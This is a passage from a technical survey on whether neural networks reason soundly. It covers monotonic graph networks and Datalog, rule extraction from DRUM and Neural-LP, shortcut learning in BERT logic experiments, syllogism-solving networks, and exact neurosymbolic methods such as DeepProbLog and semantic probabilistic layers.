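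The non-negative networks fail differently. On the last Freebase dataset, the network was 99.7% accurate, yet nearly half of the added rules were unsound for it. Each of those rules fails on a test dataset containing only its own conditions, so the failure doesn't depend on extra facts. Non-negative weights make it possible to check a rule, but they don't guarantee that the network has learned it.

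The R-GCN had no sound rules on three standard benchmarks either, where its accuracy ranged from 60% to 94%. The non-negative version was more accurate on all three.

### The trade-off when rules have exceptions

The non-negative version did much worse on datasets that combined ordinary rules with rules that have exceptions, of the form "R(x, y) implies T(x, y), unless y has relation S to something". A monotonic network cannot learn the exception, because adding the fact that y has relation S to something would have to lower the score for T(x, y), and adding facts never lowers a score in a monotonic network.

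For these datasets, Morris and colleagues also trained networks between the two extremes. After each pass through the training data, they set the smallest weights to zero, choosing the cutoff so that more than a given share of the output channels became monotonic. On the words dataset that mixes hierarchy rules with and without exceptions, the results were:

| Network | Accuracy | Added exception-free rules that are sound |
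|---|---|---|
| R-GCN | 89.0% | 0% |
| More than 0% of channels monotonic | 79.5% | 0% |
| More than 25% of channels monotonic | 71.1% | 8% |
| More than 50% of channels monotonic | 69.6% | 30% |
| All weights non-negative | 66.9% | 52% |

Accuracy falls at every step, and the share of sound rules rises or stays the same. But this trade-off depends on the data. When the added facts came only from rules without exceptions, non-negative weights usually improved test accuracy, even though the R-GCN fitted its training data more closely.

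### Networks that match a Datalog program

For some monotonic networks, there is a set of Datalog rules that derives exactly the network's predictions. *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, by Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, introduced a family of networks whose predictions are all Datalog inferences. These networks have non-negative weights and take the largest value among a node's neighbours instead of the sum.

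*On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) extends the result to sums and shows how to compute the program from the network's weights. The program may need conditions that two people are different, as in the example with two infected contacts. It can still be finite, because neighbours beyond a certain number don't affect any prediction. In the other direction, a certain class of Datalog programs can be turned into equivalent networks that take the maximum. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues discuss this correspondence at greater length in *From monotonic graph neural networks to datalog and back*.

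The equivalence covers one application of the rules. A program would have to run the network again on its own output to approach the deductive closure. Morris and colleagues prove that a rule sound for one run of the network remains sound when the rule and the network are repeated the same number of times.

Even so, many of these networks cannot learn the grandparent rule without also making false predictions. A common design computes a vector for each entity and scores a pair with a function such as DistMult. Suppose the database contains two separate families. Alice is a parent of Bob and Bob of Charlie, while David is a parent of Eve and Eve of Frank. The database records nothing else, so everyone starts with the same vector. The network does the same calculations for Alice and David in every layer, so they end up with the same vector, as do Charlie and Frank. If the network predicts that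 Alice is a grandparent of Charlie, it must also predict that she is a grandparent of Frank.

For monotonic networks that take the maximum, *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* proves a general version of this. A chain rule can be sound only if a broader rule is sound too, one whose conditions on x and y have no variable in common. For the grandparent rule, the broader rule could be:

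Grandparent(x, y) ← Parent(x, z), Parent(w, y)

This makes everyone who has a child a grandparent of everyone who has a parent. Using nodes for pairs of entities, as Morris and colleagues did in 2024, doesn't solve the problem, because such a network can predict a relation only between people who already appear together in a fact, and Alice and Charlie do not. The rules that Morris and colleagues added avoided this difficulty because the two entities in each conclusion also appear together in one of the conditions. The region-based model RESHUFFLE can represent the grandparent rule because its entities start from different random values.

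The number of sound rules is a poor measure of what a network has learned. On nellv1, a benchmark of facts collected from the web, 970 of the 980 possible rules with one condition were sound for one monotonic network in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*. It had so many sound rules because it predicted almost everything. It found every true fact, but only 52% of its predictions were correct.

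### Neural-LP and DRUM

Neural-LP (2017) and DRUM (2019) are designed to output rules. Each model learns weights for chains of relations. To score a fact, it multiplies each chain's weight by the number of paths in the data that match the chain, then adds up the results. It predicts the fact if the score exceeds the model's threshold. A separate procedure lists as rules the chains whose weight exceeds a second threshold, which the user chooses.

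The first evaluations did not check whether these rules matched the model. In *DRUM* (2019), human annotators read each system's ranked rules and marked the first one that seemed wrong. Neural-LP, for example, gave high confidence to the rule that if B is A's brother, B is A's son. The annotators could tell that such a rule is false, but not whether the model's predictions followed it.

A small example from Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, shows why the two can come apart. A DRUM model gives weight 1 to the chain "x has been in contact with z, and z has a diagnosis of y", and its threshold is 1.5. A person with one contact who has flu scores 1, and a person with two scores 2, so the model predicts flu only for people with at least two infected contacts. If the second threshold is 0.9, the procedure outputs this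 rule:

Diagnosis(x, y) ← Contact(x, z), Diagnosis(z, y)

The rule is unsound for the model because a single infected contact satisfies the rule. If the second threshold is 1.5, the procedure outputs no rules, which is sound but leaves every prediction unexplained. Wang and colleagues prove that DRUM's rules are always sound if the second threshold is at least as high as the model's own threshold.

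No ordinary Datalog program can match this model exactly. Suppose a program derives that Alice has flu because her contacts Bob and Carol both have it. If Bob and Carol are one person under two names, every condition the program used still holds, so it derives the same conclusion. But the model now finds only one path, so it makes no prediction.

The remedy is to let rules require that two people be different. For each chain, Wang and colleagues calculate how many separate matches are enough to pass the threshold. Here that number is 2 (1.5/1 rounded down, plus 1). Combining these conditions across all chains gives a sound and complete set of rules, but the computation can be very slow. Wang and colleagues also propose two restricted versions of DRUM whose rules are easier to extract, and both performed competitively on the benchmarks.

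The rules extracted from the original Neural-LP models derived only a fraction of the facts that those models predicted. *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik) changes Neural-LP so that it cannot count matches. The rules extracted from the changed model are always sound and complete, and the model performs about as well as the original on standard benchmarks.

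### Averages and attention

Many graph networks average the vectors of a node's neighbours instead of adding them. Averaging isn't monotonic even with non-negative weights, because a new neighbour can lower the average. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* proves that very few monotonic rules can be sound for such networks.

Under the flu rule, anyone who has a contact with flu is at risk. Suppose Alice has one contact with flu and m healthy ones, so the average over her contacts is 1/(m + 1). If the rule is sound, the network must predict that she is at risk however large m is. As m grows, the average approaches 0, which is the value for somebody whose contacts are all healthy. The network's score changes continuously with the average, so that person's score must also reach the threshold. The flu rule can therefore be sound only if the network predicts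 that everyone with any contact is at risk.

The experiments match the theory. On the words dataset with symmetry rules, three kinds of network with non-negative weights compare as follows, alongside the unrestricted R-GCN:

| Network | Accuracy | Added symmetry rules that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, unrestricted weights | 99.0% | None |
| Sum, non-negative weights | 100% | All |
| Maximum with a bilinear scoring function (RESCAL), non-negative weights | 94.3% | 92% |
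| Average, non-negative weights | 100% | Almost none |

The set-ups also differ in other ways, so the accuracies are only roughly comparable. Some of the rules that were sound for averaging networks are absurd. On a dataset about universities, one network predicted that everything is a publication, so the rule that classifies everything as a publication, with no conditions, was sound for it. Publications in that dataset have no incoming links, so the network cannot recognise them from their neighbours.

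*Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* also shows how to build a sound rule for any single prediction of such a network. The rule describes the entity's surroundings in full, including how many neighbours it has, so that extra neighbours cannot dilute the average. On the university dataset, these rules had 25 conditions on average, or 11 when the program first looked for a simpler rule.

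Attention takes a weighted average of a node's neighbours, using weights the network computes. *Flow-Attentional Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that standard graph attention, like plain averaging, captures the distribution of a node's neighbours but not the exact neighbourhood. The weights add up to 1, so each new neighbour reduces the weight of the others. For example, if attention scores differ by 5, a contact with flu gets about 148 times the weight of a healthy one. The infected contact then has half the total weight among 148 healthy contacts, but only about 1% among 14,800. The argument about averages therefore also applies to attention in a network with one layer.

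Research on the logic of attention has concentrated on what attention networks can express. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (Ahvonen, Funk and colleagues, 2025) studies this for graph transformers. *From Neural Networks to Logical Theories* (2025) covers graph attention networks and transformer encoders, treating the encoders as attention networks on a graph where every node is linked to every other. Such results describe a whole class of networks and don't determine which rules a particular trained network follows.

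The 2024 finding about R-GCN still holds, and the later work on averages repeats it unchanged, but it applies only to networks that add up their neighbours' vectors. The original R-GCN can also average them by dividing each sum by the number of neighbours. The proof about unbounded channels doesn't cover that version, because an average doesn't keep growing with more copies of the same entity. The results on averages cover it only if its weights are non-negative.

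### Whether a good predictor should break rules

One objection is that soundness is the wrong standard for a predictor, because real data contain exceptions. A network that follows "birds fly" on every possible dataset will be wrong about penguins. Morris and colleagues partly accept this, noting that many real datasets may have patterns that monotonic networks are too restrictive to learn. Their results on mixed datasets support this, since the R-GCN was 22 percentage points more accurate than the non-negative network on the one with hierarchy rules.

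But exceptions can't explain the main result, because the R-GCN also had no sound rules on datasets whose added facts came only from strict rules, meaning rules without exceptions. In the mixed datasets, the two kinds of rule had different relations in their conclusions, so a network could have followed the strict rules in some channels and learned the exceptions in others, but the R-GCN followed none of the strict rules.

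An unbounded channel also breaks a rule differently from a real exception. The single fact that a bird is a penguin makes it an exception to "birds fly". In an unbounded channel, any conclusion disappears once enough entities of the right kind are attached, whatever the evidence for it. A real exception can be written into the rule, as in "birds that are not penguins fly". Morris and colleagues tested only rules without "not", and they leave rules with exceptions and looser definitions of soundness to future work.

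An apparent exception to a rule may also be a true conclusion missing from the database. *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (2022) scores a rule by how often its conclusion is recorded when its conditions are met, so a score below 1 doesn't prove the rule wrong. The method therefore keeps every rule above a chosen score, and the paper calls these rules "sound". A rule can be sound in this sense even if it is false in some recorded cases and no trained network follows it.

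Since safety is a property of individual channels, a designer can apply a different standard to each one. The channels for relations with strict rules, such as "every mother is a parent", could use only non-negative weights, while the others remained free to learn exceptions. In the intermediate networks of Morris and colleagues, only some channels are monotonic, but the size of the weights determined which ones, not knowledge of which rules are strict.

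## Reasoning experiments and what their accuracy shows

Researchers usually test a reasoning system by counting how many problems it gets right. But some of the graph networks in the previous section classified over 99% of facts correctly without having any sound Datalog rules. Accuracy still gives some information about soundness, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

### What a test without errors establishes

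If a system has an error rate of p and its errors are independent, the chance that it answers n random questions correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which drops below 5% once pn exceeds 3. After n correct answers in a row, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/n. This bound is about 0.04% for 8,000 questions, and no finite number of random questions brings it to 0.

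Small error rates add up in long derivations. If each step is right 99.8% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step derivation is right about 96% of the time (0.998²⁰), and a 74-step derivation about 86%. If errors tend to occur in the same derivations, the figure for 20 steps can be anywhere between 96% and 99.8%.

The 3/n rule also covers only questions drawn in the same way as the test questions. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) compares two functions of two whole numbers. One checks whether the left number is at least as large as the right, and the other whether it is strictly larger. They disagree only when the numbers are equal, which for 32-bit numbers happens about once in 4.3 billion random pairs. A program that has learned the wrong function will almost certainly pass a million random tests, but it will fail whenever the two numbers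 are equal.

The same example shows a limit on what a program can learn from random data. György and colleagues prove that, for at least one of the two functions, a learner given fewer than about 2 billion random pairs has at least a one in four chance of failing to find the right function. They call the stricter goal of being right on every input "exact learning", a term from the computer scientist Dana Angluin. Soundness is a goal of this kind, because a single false conclusion breaks it.

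### Three experiments with tensor logic

*Implementing Tensor Logic*, by Swapn Shah and Wlodek Zadrozny, describes three experiments, one on exact tables and two on learned vectors. The exact experiment uses a table of 0s and 1s that records 1,727 parent links among 1,972 people in the Bible, with a row and a column for each person. Shah and Zadrozny applied the ancestor rules by matrix multiplication followed by a step function, as in the first section. The table stopped changing after 74 rounds, when it contained 33,945 ancestor links.

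Three further checks confirmed that every parent link appears in the Ancestor table, that another round of inference adds nothing, and that nobody is their own ancestor. These checks show that no link is missing, but they don't rule out false ones. For example, if all 1,972 people were listed with parents before their children, and each person was marked as an ancestor of everyone further down the list, the table would pass all three checks even though nearly all of its roughly 1.9 million links would be false.

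The calculation is sound because, as the first section showed, its arithmetic applies the rules exactly to any family register, and whole numbers of this size cause no rounding errors. The experiment therefore confirms something that was already provable. It also uses no embeddings, only the equivalent of one-hot vectors.

In the second experiment, Shah and Zadrozny trained a 64-number vector for each of 489 capitals, countries and world regions, and a matrix for each of the relations "is the capital of" and "is located in". The training data contained 245 facts of each kind and none that linked a capital directly to a region. To find Tokyo's region, the program multiplies Tokyo's vector by both matrices and picks the entity whose vector has the highest dot product with the result.

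The paper shows seven such questions, all answered correctly. Random guessing among the six regions would achieve this about once in 280,000 attempts, so the two matrices clearly work together. But even if the seven capitals were a random sample, an error rate of up to 35% would be consistent with the result at the 95% confidence level. Testing all 245 capitals would have given the exact error rate for this dataset. The program also returns an answer to every question, even one that has no correct answer. Asked for the continent in which Asia lies, it would still name the highest-scoring entity.

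The third experiment used FB15k-237, which has 14,541 entities, and represented each entity as a vector of 256 numbers. Each relation's matrix was built as Domingos proposes, by summing one product of vectors for every recorded fact. On the standard test, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer) was 0.307.

To test two-step reasoning, Shah and Zadrozny found cases in the training data where two facts lead from one entity through a second to a third, and another fact links the first directly to the third. They removed 2,000 of these direct links, trained the model, and tested whether multiplying the matrices for the two steps would find the third entity. On 1,000 test paths, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.335. The right answer ranked first in 24% of cases and in the top ten in 52%.

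These figures are far above chance, but they measure ranking rather than soundness. Looking up both steps in exact tables would have given the third entity every time, since both are in the training data. The model may also follow paths better than the 24% suggests, because a two-step path can have several true endpoints and the test counts only one as correct unless the others also answer the direct question. Testing soundness would require setting a threshold and counting how many accepted conclusions followed from the facts, which nobody did.

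### When accuracy depends on how the problems were made

Computer-generated problems allow a cleaner test because a program can calculate each correct answer. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used short problems in simple English about a person called Alice. Each lists facts ("Alice is smart"), if-then rules that connect adjectives, and a question about one more adjective. Forward chaining solves all of these problems in at most six steps.

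The network was BERT, a transformer language model from 2018. Zhang and colleagues first set its weights by hand to show that it can solve the task. In this version, the first layer reads the problem and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. It solved every problem of up to ten steps, so any failure after training must come from the training.

They generated training problems in two ways. In the rules-first method, the program picks facts and rules at random and then works out which adjectives are true of Alice. In the labels-first method, it decides at random which adjectives are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce every possible problem, but with different frequencies. The table shows the accuracy of trained networks by the number of steps a problem needs:

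| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| Both | Labels first, slightly changed | 98.1% | 80.3% | 55.2% |

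A network that had learned forward chaining would score the same in every row. These networks had partly learned shortcuts, such as counting the rules. In rules-first problems with 80 rules, the answer is "true" 93% of the time. More rules make "true" more likely because adding a rule can make more conclusions derivable but never fewer. When Zhang and colleagues removed this clue from most of the rules-first data, accuracy on six-step labels-first problems rose from 57% to 68%.

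Removing all such clues is impractical. The answer is "true" for 99.1% of problems with 15 facts, 58 rules and a certain average rule length. To balance this combination alone, the program would have to generate more than 55 times as much data and throw most of it away.

György and colleagues returned to these problems in 2025 and trained a transformer to write out each round of forward chaining before giving its answer. Trained only on rules-first problems, the network scored 100% on new ones and 99.9% on labels-first problems. Because it writes out the steps, it only has to learn to apply one rule at a time, while BERT had to fit the whole derivation into its layers. The gap between the two kinds of problem nearly disappeared, but a network that gets one labels-first problem in a thousand wrong is still unsound.

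### New symbols and collapsing vectors

A logical rule applies whatever symbols it contains, so another test is whether a trained network can reason about symbols it has never seen. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of about 60 to 75 million parameters on similar problems, again with written-out steps, and kept 100 symbols out of training. The networks did well on new problems with familiar symbols, but standard transformers failed when even one symbol was new, either ignoring it or replacing it with a familiar one.

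Part of the explanation lies in the embeddings. During training, the vectors of the unused symbols became nearly identical, so a problem about three new symbols looked to the network almost like a problem about one. Lazić and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between two unused vectors for ordinary gradient descent:

distance after a step ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) × distance before it

Here η is the step size and λ is the strength of weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The network's final internal vector has length at most r, and p is the highest probability that the network gives to either unused symbol on any training example. As the network learns that these symbols never occur, p falls towards 0. Once r²p is less than λ, the factor is below 1, so every further step draws the vectors closer together, and nothing in the training data pushes them apart.

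The most effective remedies kept training from shaping the embeddings. When Lazić and colleagues froze all the embeddings at their random starting values, which are nearly perpendicular, every version of the network could handle unseen symbols. Resetting the embeddings to new random values every 100 steps also worked if training included enough different symbols or the network had an added mechanism for copying symbols from the problem. So the networks reasoned best about new symbols when the symbols had random vectors like those in the second section, which carry no information about similarity. A general-purpose language model can't easily adopt this remedy because it benefits from learned embeddings.

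The collapse also occurs in the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 language models, which include 99 symbols reserved for later use. The average cosine similarity between these symbols (the dot product of their embeddings after scaling to length 1) is 0.78, compared with 0.09 between ordinary ones. When Lazić and colleagues trained this model on logic problems, it needed about 500 steps to reach 90% accuracy with adjectives or letters as symbols, and about 5,000 with the reserved symbols.

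Tests can also expose gaps in how a network combines familiar symbols. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks that learned to find truth values that make a formula true. They handled most combinations of logical operators missing from their training data, but standard transformers failed on even the simplest formulas that applied "not" to another operator in an unfamiliar combination.

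### Syllogisms as pictures and as spheres

In all these tests, there are far more possible problems than anyone could try, but Aristotle's syllogisms are few enough to check completely. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion about three categories, and each statement is one of four types: all X are Y, some X are Y, no X are Y, or some X are not Y. There are 256 forms of syllogism, of which 24 are valid. Nine of those are valid only if every category has at least one member, as Aristotle assumed.

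Euler Net, a network from 2018, learns syllogisms from pictures. Each premise is an image of two coloured circles, such as a green circle inside a blue one for "all green are blue", and the network must give the relation between the two categories that the images don't show together. *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2026) reports that Euler Net reached 99.8% accuracy on 8,000 test items after training on 80,000 examples.

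Accuracy fell to 56% when the circles had random sizes and positions. Repeatedly collecting the network's mistakes and training it on them raised accuracy to a peak of 97.8% after 19 rounds. But when this improved network was tested on each of the 24 valid forms separately, it was always right on only eight. On the other 16 it scored between 50% and 83%, where guessing gives 50%.

*An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (Dong, Liò and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, a sphere neural network, which needs no training data. The network represents each category as a circle on the surface of a sphere. "All X are Y" means circle X lies inside circle Y, and "no X are Y" means the circles are apart. "Some X are Y" means they are not apart, and "some X are not Y" means X is not inside Y.

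To test a conclusion, the network tries to draw a diagram in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false. For example, the premises might be "all surgeons are doctors" and "some doctors are pilots", and the conclusion "some surgeons are pilots". The network can place the surgeons inside the doctors and let the pilots overlap the doctors without touching the surgeons. This diagram is a counterexample, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

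The conclusion "some lawyers are not scientists" follows from the premises "some lawyers are presidents" and "no presidents are scientists". If the conclusion were false, the diagram would have to place the lawyers inside the scientists. The presidents overlap the lawyers, so they would overlap the scientists too, which contradicts the second premise. No diagram can therefore make both premises true and the conclusion false.

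The network searches by gradient descent, starting with all the circles in the same place and moving them through a fixed sequence of neighbouring relations, for instance from "inside" through "overlapping" to "apart". Dong and colleagues state that this procedure is guaranteed to find a diagram in one pass if one exists, so a failed search shows that the conclusion is valid. The search for counterexamples in Logic Tensor Networks, described earlier, has no such guarantee.

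In an earlier version of the idea, *Learning Syllogism with Euler Neural-Networks* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2020) also represented categories as balls, and scored between 99.6% and 100% on the various valid forms of syllogism. On family relations, accuracy fell as the families grew, partly because the search ran out of attempts before satisfying every statement.

The 2026 network classified all 24 valid and all 232 invalid forms correctly. Dong and colleagues repeated the test in ten different dimensions from 2 to 10,000, for 2,560 tasks in total. On a laptop, valid forms took 64 seconds on average and invalid ones 11 seconds, because the search can stop once it finds a diagram.

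Checking every form is stronger than checking a sample because it leaves no cases untested, so the 3/n rule is not needed. This works here because the network receives only the form of an argument, without words such as "surgeon" and "pilot", so one run covers every argument of that form.

The same 256 questions don't fully test a language model, because its answers can also depend on the wording. Dong, Jamnik and Liò tested all 256 forms in four different wordings on OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have since replaced. It answered all of them correctly when the categories had long random names, but only 98% when they were single letters. Even with the random names, 25 of its 256 correct answers had wrong explanations.

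The domain is also very narrow. Looking up a syllogism in a list of the 24 valid forms gives the same answers as the sphere network, with almost no computation. Dong and colleagues extended the method to 16 further patterns of argument, including "either A or B, and not A, so B", but syllogisms cannot express relations between individuals, so the method cannot handle the grandparent rule.

With more than three categories, a space can have too few dimensions to represent some consistent statements. In two dimensions, the sphere is a circle and each category is an arc. Suppose a chess club and a tennis club have no members in common, each has members in Paris, Rome and Berlin, and nobody lives in two cities. These statements are consistent. But the three cities are separate arcs, so the chess club's arc can touch all three only by covering one of them completely, and the tennis club's arc then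 cannot reach that city. A program that treated its failure to find an arrangement as proof would wrongly conclude that the statements contradict each other.

### Whether training on data can ever be enough

Dong, Jamnik and Liò conclude from the results for Euler Net and GPT-5 that no system that learns from data can match symbolic reasoning, however much data it receives. One reason they give is that "some doctors are pilots" fits three different arrangements of circles, so Euler Net's training examples can't distinguish all 24 valid forms. They see a similar problem in language models. "All A are B" and "all B are C" together imply both "all A are C" and "some A are C", but a model can't give both "all" and "some" a probability of 1, because the probabilities for the next word must add up to 1.

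Both difficulties come from the format of the answer. The probability of a word measures how likely it is to come next, not whether a statement follows. A model that is asked separately whether "some A are C" and "all A are C" follow can give each "yes" a probability close to 1. A small network that receives the number of the form, from 1 to 256, could also learn all the verdicts from examples, and anyone could check every one. The network would be memorizing, but the sphere network's test doesn't distinguish memorizing from reasoning, and the network would still have learned from data to be right on the whole domain.

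Their other reason is that a network trained to recognize objects fills in missing parts. Euler Net could output that the blue circle contains the red one even when each picture showed only a single green circle. Dong, Jamnik and Liò trained it to reject such pictures, but it then made mistakes on half-circles. Training on half-circles would move the problem to three-quarter circles, and so on without end. This is a serious problem for systems that take pictures as input, but the sphere network receives statements already in the form "all X are Y". The comparison therefore tests Euler Net on both perception and inference, and the sphere network on inference alone.

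A model can also learn a rule exactly without training on every combination of inputs. György and colleagues consider rules that a linear classifier can express, where a weighted sum of yes-or-no inputs decides the answer. They prove that one standard learning method can recover any such rule with d inputs exactly from at most 2d + 2 examples. With 100 inputs, 202 well-chosen examples are enough to get the right answer for all of the about 10³⁰ possible combinations. But someone who already knows the rule must choose the examples to suit both the rule and the learning method.

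Dong, Jamnik and Liò add that training stops at 100% accuracy, so a system can't progress beyond it. In practice, however, the weights keep changing after every answer is right, because the usual error measure for language models keeps falling as the model grows more confident. In simulations by György and colleagues, this continued training did reach an exact rule, though very slowly. But they also cite an experiment by Guy Van den Broeck, a co-author of the BERT study, in which a network started with weights that solved the logic problems exactly, and further training on those problems destroyed the exactness.

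Some trained networks generalize beyond their training problems. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a transformer trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. Its training problems needed at most four reasoning steps, but it generalized to problems that needed up to eleven.

The network from the first section that learned which points of a graph lie within six steps of each other is a counterexample to the general claim, because its designers proved the learned formula correct. The argument by Dong, Jamnik and Liò still supports the narrower point that a perfect test score can't establish exactness, which took a proof for this network.

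## Systems that leave the final inference to an exact procedure

A trained network can pass every test and still be unsound, so some designers use an exact procedure, with no learned parts, for the final inference. Learned vectors supply its inputs, such as a rule, a probability or the next step of a proof, and the procedure works out what follows. Logic alone can settle whether the procedure is sound, so the main uncertainty is the quality of the inputs. Designs differ in how much they leave to the exact procedure.

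### Learning rules and then discarding the network

Inductive logic programming searches for rules that derive every item on a list of positive examples and nothing on a list of negative ones. The usual methods need correct examples, since a single wrong label can rule out the intended answer. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, turned the search into a problem for gradient descent:

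1. A template fixes how many new relations the program may invent and what shape the rules may have. The program lists every rule that fits. Each has exactly two conditions and mentions no particular object.
2. Every candidate definition of a relation, which is a pair of rules, gets a weight. A softmax turns the weights into probabilities.
3. The program runs forward chaining with all the candidates at once, using the product version of "and" from fuzzy logic, and averages their conclusions by probability.
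4. Training adjusts the weights so that positive examples score close to 1 and negative ones close to 0.
5. The program keeps every rule whose probability is above 0.1 and drops the rest.

One task comes from a children's game in which players say "Fizz" at every multiple of 3. The program knew only which number is zero and which number follows which, up to 6. Its positive examples were 0, 3 and 6, and its negative examples were 1, 2, 4 and 5. One solution it found, with readable names for the two relations it invented, is:

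- Fizz(x) ← Zero(x)
- Fizz(x) ← Fizz(y), Plus3(y, x)
- Plus3(x, y) ← Next(x, z), Plus2(z, y)
- Plus2(x, y) ← Next(x, z), Next(z, y)

Evans and Grefenstette tested the resulting rules on 7, 8 and 9. The rules are that 0 is a Fizz number and that adding 3 to a Fizz number gives another. They are correct for whole numbers of any size, so no further testing is needed. Someone else trained an ordinary neural network on the numbers from 100 to 1,024, and it failed on the numbers below 100.

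Forward chaining with the extracted rules is sound and complete, but only relative to those rules, and training often misses the right ones. From 200 random starting points, training found the right rules 10% of the time for Fizz (divisibility by 3) and 96.5% of the time for the grandparent relation. Evans and Grefenstette reply that one can train a hundred times and keep the run that fits the examples best. This works if the best fit is also the intended rule. The seven Fizz examples are equally consistent with "0, 3, 6 and every number from 7 upwards", and only the template's limit to a few short rules favours divisibility by 3.

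A crisp rule is not necessarily correct. The method tolerates some bad data, and with 10% of the labels wrong its test error stayed at or near zero on five of six tasks. But if someone swaps all the labels when teaching it "even", it learns an equally crisp rule for "odd".

In Evans and Grefenstette's method, the extracted rules can replace the network. Inference then uses no fitted component, which is why Rocha and colleagues count the method as exact. Extraction caused trouble for Neural-LP and DRUM because people read the rules as a description of the network, which went on making the predictions. Evans and Grefenstette's program needs a lot of memory because it stores a value for every possible fact and a weight for every pair of candidate rules. They tested it only on small tasks, with relations of at most two arguments. The objects in these tasks are plain symbols without embeddings,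 so nothing learned about one carries over to a similar one.

### Exact probabilities from a network's guesses

Networks are most useful for input that does not arrive as symbols, such as photographs. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which each basic fact has a probability, by letting a neural network supply some of these probabilities. The inference uses only the network's outputs, not its internal vectors.

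In one of their examples, a player flips two coins and draws a ball from an urn. The player wins if the ball is red or at least one coin shows heads. A network looks at photographs of the coins and gives the first a 0.9 chance of being heads and the second a 0.2 chance. Suppose the chance of a red ball is 0.5. The program answers "did the player win?" in four steps:

1. It collects the facts and rules that bear on the question.
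2. It rewrites them as one formula: heads on the first coin, or heads on the second, or a red ball.
3. It compiles the formula into a form whose alternatives never overlap: heads on the first coin; or tails on the first and heads on the second; or two tails and a red ball.
4. It multiplies within each alternative and adds the results: 0.9 + 0.1×0.2 + 0.1×0.8×0.5 = 0.96.

The third step makes the answer exact. Adding the three original probabilities would give 1.6, because cases in which several conditions hold are counted more than once.

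The 0.96 is exact for the probabilities that went in. If the first coin shows tails and glare misled the network, a better network would have given a probability of heads close to 0, and the same calculation would have produced about 0.6. The inference is correct in both cases. The calculation also treats the facts as independent. If the same bad light affects both photographs, they may not be, and the chance of two tails can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, which puts the chance of winning anywhere from 0.95 to 1.

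Keeping the rules outside the network helps a system handle larger problems than those it was trained on. Manhaeve and colleagues trained a system on pairs of handwritten digits, labelled only with their sum. After a small change to the program and no further training, the system could add three-digit numbers. Accuracy fell somewhat because the network now had to read six digits correctly instead of two. In a sorting task, the program specified the algorithm and the network learned only when to swap two numbers. After training on lists of two to six numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 without error. A rival system that learned the same step within a program scored 21% on lists of 64 after training on lists of four.

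Exact inference can require a lot of computation, however. Training the sorting program took 11 seconds with lists of two and 245 seconds with lists of six. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that the calculation is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Compiling the formula can make it exponentially larger. They point to algorithms that compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability, gradually bring them closer together, and can stop at any time. These algorithms still offer a guarantee, though a weaker one, because the exact answer always lies between the bounds.

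### Building the rules into the output layer

DeepProbLog applies rules to a network's outputs. Another design uses the rules to restrict which outputs the network can produce. An older and simpler method adds a penalty to the training error whenever the outputs break a rule. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, point out that this makes violations rarer but does not rule them out on new inputs. Training trades the penalty off against other terms in the error, and the penalty no longer applies once training ends.

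Their semantic probabilistic layer replaces the last layer of a network. The layer takes the probability of each combination of labels, multiplies it by 1 if the combination satisfies the rules and by 0 if it does not, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the rule is "every cat is an animal", and that a network gives a picture a 0.6 chance of showing a cat and, independently, a 0.45 chance of showing an animal:

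| Labels | Network alone | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and animal | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Cat but not animal | 0.33 | 0 |
| Animal but not cat | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Neither | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Adding the layer changes the network's most likely answer from a cat that is not an animal to a cat that is an animal. The layer gives the forbidden combination zero probability for every input. Because there are too many combinations to list, it represents both the probabilities and the rules as compatible circuits of sums and products, which lets it compute the total in time proportional to the size of the combined circuit. The network's embedding of the input sets the numbers in the circuit. In tests on classification with nested categories, finding routes across a map and predicting preferences, the layer was more accurate than the alternatives and never broke a rule.

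A system can obey a rule without drawing the conclusion that the rule allows. If the network in the example had given "animal" a chance of 0.2, the layer's most likely answer would have been "neither", at 0.62, which satisfies the rule by giving up the premise. Labels can also satisfy the rule and be wrong, as when a picture of a car is labelled "cat" and "animal".

The rules must also refer to a fixed list of labels. Imposing the grandparent rule on 1,000 people would require one copy for every choice of x, y and z, which is a billion copies.

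### Checking each step

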